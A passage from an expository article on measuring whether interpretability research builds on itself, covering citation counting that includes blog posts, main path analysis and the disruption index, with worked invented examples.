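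Blog posts and forums also contain checks on earlier work. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a web article from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats Anthropic's method on the small model GPT-2, and neither the replication nor the original is in the usual databases. Forum posts listed under *Transformer Circuits* include an open-source replication of Anthropic's crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that can compare two models, and a 2026 critique of the transcoders used in circuit tracing. Leaving these out would remove some of the best evidence on whether earlier results hold up.

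The first objection is that nobody has formally reviewed most posts. Distill's editors, who had run a review process themselves, credit peer review with filtering out weak papers and protecting against results that others can't reproduce, though they doubt how well it catches errors. The lack of review is a reason to be careful about treating a post's claims as established, but a weaker reason to ignore the post, because cumulativeness depends on whether claims hold up, and claims in reviewed papers may not hold up either.

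An author can edit a blog or forum post after others have cited it, so a reader who follows the link may find a different claim from the one the citing paper used. Saved copies help, but they miss any edits made before someone started saving them.

Dense linking within one community is harder to deal with. Adding a link takes almost no effort, and forum members read one another. In the 2022 corpus, six researchers had published more than 60 articles each, while most had published fewer than five. If every link counted as a citation, a small group of friends who talk constantly could look like a highly cumulative field.

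An invented example shows how much these choices affect the count. Suppose 90 papers cite an article's web version and 30 cite its preprint, with 10 papers citing both. Fifty forum posts also link to the article, and checking them by hand shows that 20 build on its results or methods.

| What counts (invented numbers) | Total |
|---|---|
| Papers citing the preprint | 30 |
| Papers citing either version | 110 |
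| Those papers and the posts that build on the article | 130 |
| Those papers and every post that links to it | 160 |

Raising the count from 30 to 110 only corrects an error, and anyone studying interpretability should make that correction even if they distrust forum posts. The choice between 110 and 130 is a matter of judgement, so a study should report both, along with how many of the 20 additional posts share an author with the original article. If 8 do, only 12 are evidence that anyone else built on it. The figure of 160 mostly adds conversation, so it shouldn't be used as a citation count.

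## Counting citations and tracing lines of descent

Most citation studies measure how much attention a field's papers attract, which is easier than measuring whether the field builds on itself. The main citation study of interpretability, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), is one of these. It examines how much interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing (NLP).

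### A graph of 185,384 papers

They began with the 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. They then used Semantic Scholar to add the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. They defined the field broadly, as any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP models, methods or systems behave or work inside. A study of a model's robustness therefore counts even if it doesn't examine the model's activations.

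Mosbach and colleagues identified 477 interpretability papers from their conference tracks. For papers without a track label, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of relevant papers it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. Many of the papers it misclassified could plausibly have gone to the track it chose. On 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right about every paper it classified as interpretability, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers.

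The team calls this conservative because it undercounts the field. But the undercount exaggerates one important result, the share of citations that come from outside the field. When the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to other interpretability work count as outside citations. If half of all citations really came from inside the field, and the classifier missed papers at the same rate throughout, the measured inside share would be 21%.

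### Influence on the rest of NLP

A few famous papers can receive most of a field's citations, which makes averages misleading. The study therefore uses the citation success index, the probability that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another. In an invented example, three interpretability papers have 1, 2 and 300 citations, and three translation papers have 5, 6 and 7. The interpretability papers average 101 citations and the translation papers 6. But the interpretability paper has more citations in only three of the nine possible pairings, all involving the paper with 300, so the index is 3/9, or 33%.

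An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more often than a machine translation paper from the same year. Only two tracks, ethics and large language models, ranked above interpretability that year.

Based on the classifier's labels, most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field. The classifier makes errors, so the team's check on papers with official track labels is more trustworthy. In that smaller citation graph, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37%) came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of references in the large language models track but 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track.

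Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. To calculate it, researchers take every pair of other papers, find the fraction of the shortest paths between them that run through the paper, and add up the fractions. A high score suggests that the paper connects separate areas of research. The median score for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median for the large language models track, 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The scores correlated only modestly with citation counts (0.33), so they provide some information that citation counts don't. But a paper can also score well because papers in two areas both cite it in their introductions.

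Semantic Scholar's software labels each citation as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. These labels contain errors, but the pattern was clear. Influential interpretability papers were cited mostly for background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Among the most cited papers outside interpretability, methods citations were the most common, as expected, since many of these papers introduced popular datasets and models.

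A background citation can still reflect real influence. Mosbach and colleagues found that many interpretability papers offer new metaphors for models, such as a "residual stream" that components read from and write to. Someone who designs a method around such an idea may cite its source only in the introduction.

To see what form this influence took, two team members coded the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside the field that Semantic Scholar had marked as heavily influenced by at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of them proposed new methods. Some proposed ways to improve how a model learns from examples in its prompt, and cited an analysis of what such examples do. Others proposed ways to reduce bias, and cited datasets for measuring stereotypes. Those datasets count as interpretability only under a very broad definition, and the ten most cited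 papers are the ones most likely to have influenced other work. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that interpretability never leads to better models.

Interpretability research has less influence on the most prominent work in NLP. Among the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, Semantic Scholar marked 22 as strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that leading papers acknowledge interpretability findings, but that these findings probably don't drive the work.

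They also surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Among those outsiders, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought recent progress in NLP would have been possible without interpretability, but slower. Those who worked on interpretability or read more of it rated its contribution lower. The respondents chose to take part, and 41% were PhD students, so the percentages may not represent the wider community.

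One survey team asked what the field lacked. A quarter of those who answered mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding, and a tenth mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. The team coded only 42 answers, so these are just a few people, but they describe a field whose results don't yet fit together.

### Why this isn't a measure of accumulation

The study shows that NLP researchers read interpretability papers, cite them, and sometimes design methods around them. It gives much less evidence on whether interpretability researchers do the same with one another's work. The citation success index would be the same if every citation came from machine translation papers. Betweenness is high for papers that connect areas, whether or not anyone extends them. By design, the 456 hand-coded papers all come from outside interpretability, so they are evidence of its impact on other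 research.

Mosbach and Mor Geva, who both worked on the study, later co-wrote the position paper by Orgad and colleagues, which reads the same results less favourably. It calls the field's impact "predominantly conceptual" and notes that most citations don't credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This fits the background labels, but it is still a judgement about usefulness outside interpretability.

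The starting set also leaves out much of the field, including the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the BlackboxNLP workshop, and everything on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs. Work from those places could enter the graph only if it cited an ACL or EMNLP paper or was cited by one. The survey partly compensates, because respondents could name any paper that had influenced them. The starting papers end in 2023, before most research on SAEs, and Mosbach and colleagues say their results can't be used to judge the impact of today's work.

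Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis for the newer mechanistic literature. Ochiai and Matsuo's *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) is a later study, but its data are older, ending in early 2021. They compared how papers on a topic changed after a landmark year with how other papers changed over the same period, and estimated that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability. The comparison is valid only if the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and in several cases they hadn't. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025, but it maps co-authorship to study the divide between safety and ethics.

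The literature graph in *Mechanist* would be a better starting point for a new study. It holds about 13,000 works on mechanistic interpretability, and three people who checked 100 of its records found over 90% of them accurate. The graph was designed to help an AI system find relevant research, so anyone measuring accumulation with it would first have to check its citation links.

### How much the field cites itself

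A more direct measure is the share of references in interpretability papers that go to other interpretability papers. The 37% above is the share of citations *received* from inside the field. Either share can be high while the other is low, since a field may cite mostly its own earlier work and still have many outside readers.

The official track labels allow a rough estimate. If 477 papers made 846 citations to one another, each cited fewer than two others on average. The average looks low because it excludes references to papers from other venues, and because the earliest papers had almost nothing in the set to cite.

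*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) provides a complete worked example from another small field, research on drawing insights from tables. Software extracted 8,473 references from 180 works. Matching their titles against the sample, and adding some links the software had missed, gave 999 citations within the field, or about 12%. The analysis was meant to support the suspicion that people who described the same problem under different names kept arriving at similar designs without knowing of one another's work. Interpretability researchers should find that suspicion familiar.

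A figure like 12% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a large, old field has more of its own work to cite than a small, new one. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple baseline for 32,559 papers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision. NLP papers made up 41% of the collection, so if authors ignored field boundaries, about 41% of the links from any field would lead to NLP. Each community favoured its own work by this standard, and NLP and vision were the furthest apart. Most of the links come from claims and similarities in the text, but citations showed the same pattern.

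Interpretability papers supplied 37% of the citations to interpretability, more than five times what their numbers would predict, since they were about 7% of the ACL and EMNLP papers with track labels. Papers in any specialism will disproportionately cite each other to some extent because they share a subject. By the classifier's labels, interpretability ranked near the middle of the tracks on this measure, so this evidence doesn't suggest that it is unusually inward-looking.

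A single in-field share can also hide a lack of citations between groups, such as the two communities that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, dealt with this problem in explainable AI, a field that overlaps with interpretability in the broad sense. They let an algorithm find groups of papers with dense citations among them, then measured the transfer between any two groups as

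*p* = citations between the groups / (papers in one group × papers in the other)

Dividing by the number of possible pairs keeps large groups from looking well connected just because of their size. Cunningham and Greene found limited transfer from older foundational topics to current ones, a few isolated application areas, and gaps between groups working on related subjects. These gaps matter more than the overall share for a study of accumulation, because they show where researchers could have built on existing work and apparently didn't.

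### The age of references

If a field builds on lasting results, its papers should keep citing old work. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found that the average age of references in AI papers fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how fast these fields produce new knowledge, not to forgetting.

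Growth alone can greatly lower the average age of a field's references. Suppose a long-established field publishes *g* times as many papers each year as the year before, and each paper's references are chosen at random from all papers published in earlier years. The average reference is then *g*/(*g* − 1) years old. That is 11 years if the field grows 10% a year (*g* = 1.1), and 2 years if its output doubles every year. Mechanistic interpretability's output has recently more than doubled each year, so its references would be young even if nobody preferred recent work.

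*Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that many fields cited recent papers more than the growth in publications would explain, and that NLP and machine learning had the strongest preference for recent work among the fields compared. The study leaves open whether this is a healthy sign of a maturing field or a sign of insularity. Neither study reports results for interpretability separately.

Even a reliable figure for the average age of work cited in interpretability papers would be hard to interpret. If every paper cited only work from the previous year, the average would be one year whether teams were improving on last year's methods or discarding them. Old work can also drop out of reference lists because it succeeded. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns that researchers may stop citing a method once everyone knows it, or may cite only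 the software that implements it. This could easily happen to activation patching.

Following papers from one year forwards is more informative. Researchers could take the interpretability papers of 2022, count their citations from interpretability papers in each later year, and divide each year's count by the number of interpretability papers published that year. A slow decline in this ratio would suggest that the work lasted, but a fast decline would be ambiguous, since later papers might have absorbed the work or discarded it. The disruption index is one attempt to distinguish these cases.

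### Main path analysis

Reference age measures each citation separately, but research accumulates through chains of papers that each extend an earlier one. Main path analysis looks for the chain that most routes through a citation graph follow. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced the method in 1989, and according to *Order in Innovation* (2023), its first application traced the advances that led to the discovery of DNA's structure.

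Here is an invented example with seven papers. Paper A shows that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Papers B and C each cite A and propose a method for separating those meanings. D cites B and C and combines their methods. E cites D and applies the result to a new model. F cites C and D and fixes a defect. G cites E and F and uses both to find a circuit.

Links run from the cited paper to the citing one, in the direction that ideas travel. To count the routes from A to any paper, add up the counts for the papers it cites. B and C each have 1, so D has 1 + 1 = 2. E has 2, F has 1 + 2 = 3, and G has 2 + 3 = 5. Then count backwards from G in the same way. E and F each have 1 route to G, D has 2, B has 2, and C has 3, because it leads to both D and F. The number of routes through a link is the count up to its start multiplied by the count from its end:

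| Link (invented papers) | Routes from A to its start | Routes from its end to G | Routes through the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A → C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B → D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C → D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C → F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D → E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D → F | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E → G | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| F → G | 3 | 1 | 3 |

This is the search path count, and *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* (Batagelj, 2003) gives an efficient way to compute it. The main path is the route whose links have the highest total count. Here it is A–C–D–F–G, with 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10. The other four routes total 9, 9, 8 and 7.

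The example also shows how this differs from betweenness. Four of the five routes from A to G pass through D, but the shortest, A–C–F–G, does not, so A and G add nothing to D's betweenness.

A field has many starting points and many recent papers that nobody has cited yet, so researchers usually add an artificial start and end to the graph. This makes the missing references of web articles more harmful, because each of those articles becomes a false starting point.

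The margin between 10 and 9 is small, so relying on a single path is risky. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on artificial graphs and more than twenty real ones, and found that many papers off the main path were about as important as those on it. They recommend keeping every paper that lies on a longest chain (one with the most links), which is also easier to calculate. In the example, this keeps all seven papers, while the main path drops B and E.

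#### Surveys and fashionable citations

Surveys distort the result because they cite widely and many later papers cite them. If we add an invented survey, S, which cites A, B, C and D and which E and F cite, the number of routes from A to G rises from 5 to 15, and 10 of them pass through S. The main path becomes A–C–D–S–F–G. F still builds on D, whose method it repairs, but the path now reaches F through S, which introduced no method. Interpretability has several large surveys, so researchers should calculate the path with and without them.

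A single fashionable citation can do as much damage. Suppose that F never used C and cited it only because everyone does. Without that link, the original seven papers have four routes from A to G, and all four score 8. The method therefore chose C over B, and F over E, only because of that citation.

Jiang and Liu (2023), in *Extracting the evolutionary backbone of scientific domains*, found similar problems in real data from computational linguistics. The standard method tends to follow two background citations instead of the direct link between a paper and the one it extends. In one case, the path between two papers ran through 16 citations. When Jiang and Liu kept only citations that marked an extension or a motivation, the distance fell to 5. But this filtering leaves few links, because extensions made up only about 4% of the citations in their labelled data, so a handful of wrong labels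 could break a real chain or create a false one.

A more technical problem is that citations can form loops. The method assumes that following citations forwards never leads back to the same paper, but authors revise preprints and web articles to cite newer work. If an article's 2026 version cites a paper that had cited its 2024 version, merging the two versions creates a loop. *Main path analysis on cyclic citation networks*, by Jiang, Zhu and Chen, discusses ways of handling loops without removing them by hand. For interpretability, a simple precaution is to record which version each citation came from and ignore references added in later revisions.

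Any graph with a chain of citations has a main path, even if researchers in the field cite each other only out of politeness, so finding one is not by itself evidence of accumulation. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) describes a main path as an algorithmic construct that needs validation. Researchers can validate one by reading its papers and recording, for each link, what the later paper took from the earlier one. They can also shuffle the citations at random, keeping each paper's date and number of references, and compare the longest chains of extensions before and after. If the real chains are not longer than the shuffled ones, their length is not evidence that the field builds on itself.

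## Scoring papers as disruptive or consolidating

The disruption index (D) is meant to measure whether a paper, called the focal paper, adds to older work or replaces it. It is based on whether people who cite the focal paper also cite the works in its reference list. If they do, the paper may have added to those works, and if they don't, it may have replaced them.

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 to study patents. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) write in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* that Funk and Owen-Smith wanted to separate inventions that challenge existing technology from inventions that reinforce it, a difference that citation totals don't measure. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the index to scientific papers in 2019 and reported that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. In 2023, Michael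 Park, Erin Leahey and Funk used it to argue that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. Much of the later debate about the index concerns one of these two findings.

### The three counts

The formula is

*D* = (*Ni* − *Nj*) / (*Ni* + *Nj* + *Nk*)

- *Ni* is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- *Nj* is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
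- *Nk* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

Scores run from −1 to 1. Researchers call a paper with a positive score disruptive and one with a negative score consolidating or developmental.

For example, if 40 later papers cite only the focal paper, 120 cite it and at least one of its references, and 240 cite only its references, then *D* = (40 − 120) / (40 + 120 + 240) = −0.20, so the paper counts as mildly consolidating.

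*Nk* counts later papers that cite the focal paper's references but not the focal paper itself, so a higher *Nk* ought to lower the score. But *Nk* appears only in the denominator, so increasing it lowers positive scores and raises negative ones. If *Ni* is 10 and *Nj* is 90, for example, raising *Nk* from 0 to 100 moves D from −0.80 to −0.40. Leibel and Bornmann list this inconsistency among the index's main defects.

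### What a field's average would suggest

If interpretability papers had a negative average score, later papers that cite one of them would usually cite its predecessors too, as the accumulation hypothesis predicts. A positive average would look like replacement, because later papers would usually cite the paper without its predecessors. For example, they might cite the newest SAE design and no longer mention the designs it improved on.

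Neither average measures cumulativeness. Suppose a field has four papers, each of which extends the one before and cites nothing else. The third paper cites the second but not the first, so the second scores +1, and the third scores +1 for the same reason. These are the most disruptive scores possible, even though the field is as cumulative as it can be. Now suppose every paper in a field cites the same ten famous works and uses none of them. Any of these papers that later ones cite would score below zero, although nothing has accumulated. The scores would be close to zero because most later papers would cite the famous works but not the focal paper, which makes *Nk* large. D also doesn't measure whether a result held up, which is half of what cumulativeness means.

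A single score can also hide similarities between papers. Leibel and Bornmann repeat an example with two papers, each of which has 10 later papers citing it without the older work it references. One has *Nj* = 10 and *Nk* = 100, and the other has *Nj* = 100 and *Nk* = 10. Their scores are 0 and −0.75, but the share of later papers that cite only the focal paper is 10 out of 120 for both. By that measure, they are equally disruptive. The second scores lower because ten times as many later papers cite both it and the older work.

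A negative average is not unusual either. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, found that 62% of 42 million journal articles scored zero or below. A figure for interpretability would mean little without figures for other machine-learning subfields of similar age and growth.

Nobody appears to have published such scores for interpretability. The closest evidence is about AI in general, and it is mixed. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. One of the exceptions found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, but another study found that AI patents became less disruptive. Three of the five people who compiled the catalogue also wrote the 2023 paper that announced the general decline, so they aren't neutral, but they do list the exceptions.

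### When the references are blog posts

Suppose that some of the references in the invented example are blog posts, and that the database therefore misses half of the citations to the focal paper's references. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each later paper cites at most one of those references. Of the 120 papers that cite the focal paper with a reference, 60 now seem to cite the focal paper alone. That makes *Ni* 100 and *Nj* 60. Of the 240 papers that cite only a reference, 120 no longer seem to have any connection to the focal paper, so *Nk* falls to 120:

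*D* = (100 − 60) / (100 + 60 + 120) = +0.14

The same paper, with the same readers, now scores as disruptive instead of consolidating. If the database missed every citation to its references, the paper would score +1.

Changing the formula doesn't solve this. Some researchers drop *Nk* to avoid the inconsistency described above, and others report the shares of *Ni* and *Nj* separately. Both alternatives go wrong in the same direction as D:

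| Score (invented numbers) | All citations recorded | Half the citations to references missing |
|---|---|---|
| D | −0.20 | +0.14 |
| D without *Nk* | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Share citing only the focal paper | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Share citing it with a reference | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Missing citations can occasionally lower D instead of raising it. If the database missed half of the *Nk* citations but none of the others, D would fall to −0.29. But a false rise is more likely in interpretability, because the people who cite a paper and the people who cite its references are often the same people citing the same web articles.

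The Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index generally doesn't cover citations to English-language publications, so a Chinese paper that cites only English work appears to have no predecessors. Leibel and Bornmann report that 27.5% of the papers in one sample from that index scored exactly 1, compared with under 2% in four of the five disciplines sampled from Web of Science.

Omitting one important reference can distort a paper's score. In another case that Leibel and Bornmann describe, deleting a single highly cited work from a paper's reference list raised the paper's score from −0.541 to −0.176, while deleting less cited references had little or no effect. This is a problem for interpretability because some of its most widely cited works, such as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are web articles, and links to them can be missing from citation data. The missing links have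 to be restored, by matching web addresses and titles to posts, before any papers are scored.

### Competition with one famous reference

Lin and colleagues argue that people have misunderstood what D measures. In their account, it reflects whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, and they suggest renaming it the displacement index. The argument starts by rewriting the formula:

*D* = [(*Ni* − *Nj*) / (*Ni* + *Nj*)] ÷ [1 + *Nk* / (*Ni* + *Nj*)]

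The first bracket depends only on papers that cite the focal paper. In the invented example it equals −80/160, or −0.5. The second bracket depends on how much attention the references get compared with the focal paper, and it equals 1 + 240/160, or 2.5. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.20, as before.

Lin and colleagues found that the most-cited work in a paper's reference list typically receives about 40% of all citations to the works in that list, so this one work largely determines the size of the second part. Only about 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference, which explains why nearly all scores are close to zero. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is an exception. It scores 0.96, and its most-cited reference is a rival model by Pauling and Corey that it replaced.

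The evidence for this reading is decent but not conclusive. Twenty scholars nominated disruptive and consolidating papers in their own fields, and D agreed well with their choices, averaging 0.21 for the disruptive papers and −0.011 for the consolidating ones. However, the scholars had seen examples of each kind beforehand, and people asked for nominations will pick extreme cases. Lin and colleagues also report that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 52% of the time, against 1.4% if fields were paired at random. But most papers cite work in their own field, so this comparison shows little about displacement.

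If the account is right, ordinary D is a poor tool for interpretability. The most-cited reference in an interpretability paper will often be the paper that introduced a language model or the transformer architecture, which its author was not trying to displace. Suppose the paper in the invented example also cites a famous model paper that 100,000 otherwise unrelated papers cite. *Nk* rises to 100,240 and D shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.0008, even though interpretability researchers use the example paper exactly as before. The obvious remedy is to count only references to other interpretability research.

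*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) makes the more basic objection that people cite for many reasons, so leaving out an older work doesn't show that a newer one has overturned it. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper cited three times can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers don't cite its references, though nobody would call it a breakthrough. They also took the data from a study that used D to compare countries and added the labels missing from its chart. Iraq and Nigeria came first, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles, while China had 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in some countries may be replacing widely cited international references with local ones.

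Something similar could easily happen in interpretability. If newcomers under the mechanistic label cite one another's papers on probing and skip the older language-processing literature, the papers they cite will score as disruptive. Work that Saphra and Wiegreffe's informants complained was reinvention would then look like a break with the past. This may be the most serious problem for a study of cumulativeness, because such a study needs to detect rediscovery.

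### Empty reference lists and long ones

A work with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because *Nj* and *Nk* are both zero. Holst and colleagues argued that such works explain the decline in disruptiveness that Park, Leahey and Funk had reported. Databases contain more of them from earlier decades, so average scores would fall over time even if science hadn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they remove these works. Using the critics' dataset, they found a fall of 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about 20% of the works they could match in that dataset were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books.

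Holst and colleagues had checked 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Park and colleagues looked up the same papers in Web of Science, which held 48 of them, and found that 45 had their references properly recorded. The two groups draw opposite conclusions about the decline, but they agree that databases often omit the references of papers that have them, and the check supports this. Some important papers do cite nothing, as Park and colleagues point out, so it is better to look at the original than to delete every such paper automatically.

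Another dispute is about how long reference lists affect D. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed 47 million papers and found that average D falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then levels off near zero. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them by coincidence. To see how much of the fall was mechanical, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number each paper gave and received almost unchanged. The shuffled graphs reproduced about 85% of the fall, even though they contained no information about which papers had displaced which.

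Huang and Xie proposed an alternative called 1D. It uses the same formula to score the focal paper against one reference at a time, then averages the results. With this index, large teams scored as more disruptive, which reversed the finding about team size.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), one of whom (Wu) had co-written the criticized 2019 paper, replied within the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms. It extended another team's recent result with rubidium. Its D score is −0.55, which fits a paper that extends earlier work, but its 1D score is +0.61.

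This happens because a focal paper gets a negative score against a reference only if more than half of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite that reference. A reference with few citations can't reach that number, so the score against it is always positive, and most reference lists contain many such works.

Suppose that all 360 papers in *Nj* and *Nk* in the invented example cite the same well-known reference. The focal paper also has three obscure references. Only four of the 360 papers cite each one, and two of those four also cite the focal paper. D is still −0.20, and so is the score against the well-known reference, but the score against each obscure one is (158 − 2) / (158 + 2 + 2) = +0.96. The average of the four scores is +0.67, so adding three rarely cited references changes the paper's classification from consolidating to disruptive.

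Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that weights each reference by its citations, and it gives about −0.15 here. That seems a reasonable answer to the objection, but they ran their main tests on the unweighted version.

Both criticisms about reference lists have some merit. Lin and colleagues found no consistent link between D and the number of references, while 1D rose with it. In an independent test, *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) found that D falls as reference lists lengthen and that 1D rises even more strongly.

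### Testing the scores against prizes

One way to check a disruption index is to see whether it gives high scores to papers that experts already consider breakthroughs, such as those linked to prizes. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prize-linked paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

In the largest comparison of indices, published in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eight on 10.7 million papers. They measured how well each index picked out papers linked to the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize and the Lasker Awards in medicine, along with milestone papers in physics and *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. D had an average AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while plain citation counts had 0.95.

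They set two main criteria. An index should have an AUC above 0.5 for every group of honoured papers, and it should improve noticeably on what citation counts achieve alone. Three indices met the first criterion:

- 1D, with an average AUC of 0.88
- ND, which divides *Nk* by the number of references and leaves *Nj* out of the numerator, with 0.83
- D5, which counts a paper in *Nj* only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references, with 0.81

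None of these three added enough to citation counts. The other five, including D, did add something for Turing Award papers but failed the first criterion, so no index met both criteria.

Zhou and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because a disruption index isn't meant to predict prizes. They say that expecting it to do so is like expecting a fitness test for schoolchildren to pick out future world champions. Prize-winning papers are also very highly cited, which gives citation counts a built-in advantage. They think the most urgent need is a better set of test papers that are clearly disruptive but well below the level of a Nobel Prize.

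The sodium paper won a Nobel Prize for consolidating an earlier discovery, and Lin and colleagues found that 21% of 511 Nobel-winning papers had negative scores. When they ignored the sign of D and used only its size, its AUC for Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Because prizes go to papers at both ends of the scale, a test based on prizes can't show whether an index has the sign right, which is what matters for measuring cumulativeness.

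The results also depend heavily on the data. For Nobel papers alone, the AUC of ordinary D was 0.78 in that study, 0.73 in Huang and Xie's, and 0.53 in Zhou and colleagues', which covered only papers from 1990 onwards. Because the index's performance varies this much even on some of the most famous papers in science, small differences between interpretability and another field aren't convincing.

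### Why a young field is especially hard to score

A paper's D score takes years to stabilize. Leibel and Bornmann cite a recommendation to wait at least three years. Lin and colleagues think ten or more may be necessary, particularly for disruptive papers, which tend to gain recognition slowly. At the end of 2026, only papers from 2016 or earlier have ten years of citations, and almost nothing in mechanistic interpretability is that old.

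Scores also tend to rise as papers age. Zhou and colleagues found that more than 60% of papers had a higher D ten years after publication than after five. This may be because people gradually stop citing a paper's predecessors. If a researcher calculated D today for every interpretability paper, the older papers' scores would have had more time to rise, so scores would seem to fall from one year's papers to the next, as if the field were becoming more consolidating. The young-field hypothesis predicts the same pattern, so the drift could produce false support for it.

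Newer papers have more earlier work to cite, and their longer reference lists would push the result in the same direction. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) raised this problem for science as a whole, and it should be worse in a field whose output has more than doubled each year. Missing blog posts mostly push scores up instead. These errors may not cancel out, because they affect different papers.

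Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, studied about two million articles, mostly biomedical, from 2021 to 2024. From 2023 onwards, papers whose text showed more signs of AI assistance tended to have higher disruption scores, even among papers by the same author in the same field. The study is observational and its measure of AI use is indirect. Still, if interpretability's scores rose after 2023, a change in how people write and choose references could be one explanation.

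### A defensible procedure

Given these problems, D can be at most minor evidence about interpretability. A study that uses it should take the following steps.

1. Repair the reference lists first, and decide how to merge different versions of a work before seeing any scores. In *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?*, Yang (2026) gives a small example in which a merged paper scores 0.25, then 1 after further merging elsewhere in the graph. The study should also report what share of each paper's references it recovered. Some researchers keep only papers with complete lists, but this would remove many of the papers that cite web articles.

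2. Calculate several scores: D, D5, D without *Nk*, and the citation-weighted version of 1D. The separate shares of *Ni* and *Nj* are useful for explaining any disagreement between them. Alongside averages, the study should report the percentage of papers with a positive score, because Lin and colleagues note that the sign depends less on the length of the reference list. It should also say how many papers had too few citations to score, since neglected work is evidence about accumulation.

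3. Use fixed citation windows. Yan and Ni counted citations only within 12, 18 or 24 months of publication, so that papers from different years had equal time to collect them. Windows of two, three and five years would suit interpretability, leaving out any paper too recent to have a full window. Clocks should start when a work first appeared, including on the web. Windows this short describe a paper's early reception, and the study should present the result that way.

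4. Run a multiverse analysis, which means repeating the calculation under every reasonable combination of choices instead of picking one.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, applied multiverse analysis to the dispute about team size. They combined five versions of the index, four citation windows and several statistical choices, which gave 320 specifications. Larger teams had significantly lower scores in 69% of them. In most of the rest, the effect was close to zero or positive. The choice of index was among the most influential decisions, along with whether to compare papers by the same author and whether to control for citation counts. They also removed the specifications they considered hard to justify, including every one with a five-year window. Larger teams were less disruptive in 58 of the 60 that remained, but the effect was too small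 to matter much in practice.

A study of interpretability could choose among four scores and three windows, draw the field's boundary narrowly or broadly, include all references or only those to interpretability research, and count or ignore surveys as citing works. These choices would give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications. If 90 have the same sign, the result is fairly robust, but if only 50 do, there is no result. Leibel and Bornmann narrowed their list after seeing the first set of results and gave reasons for each cut, but settling the list in advance is safer. The unrepaired citation graph shouldn't be among the 96 because it is known to be wrong, though running it separately would show how much the missing blog posts had distorted the scores.

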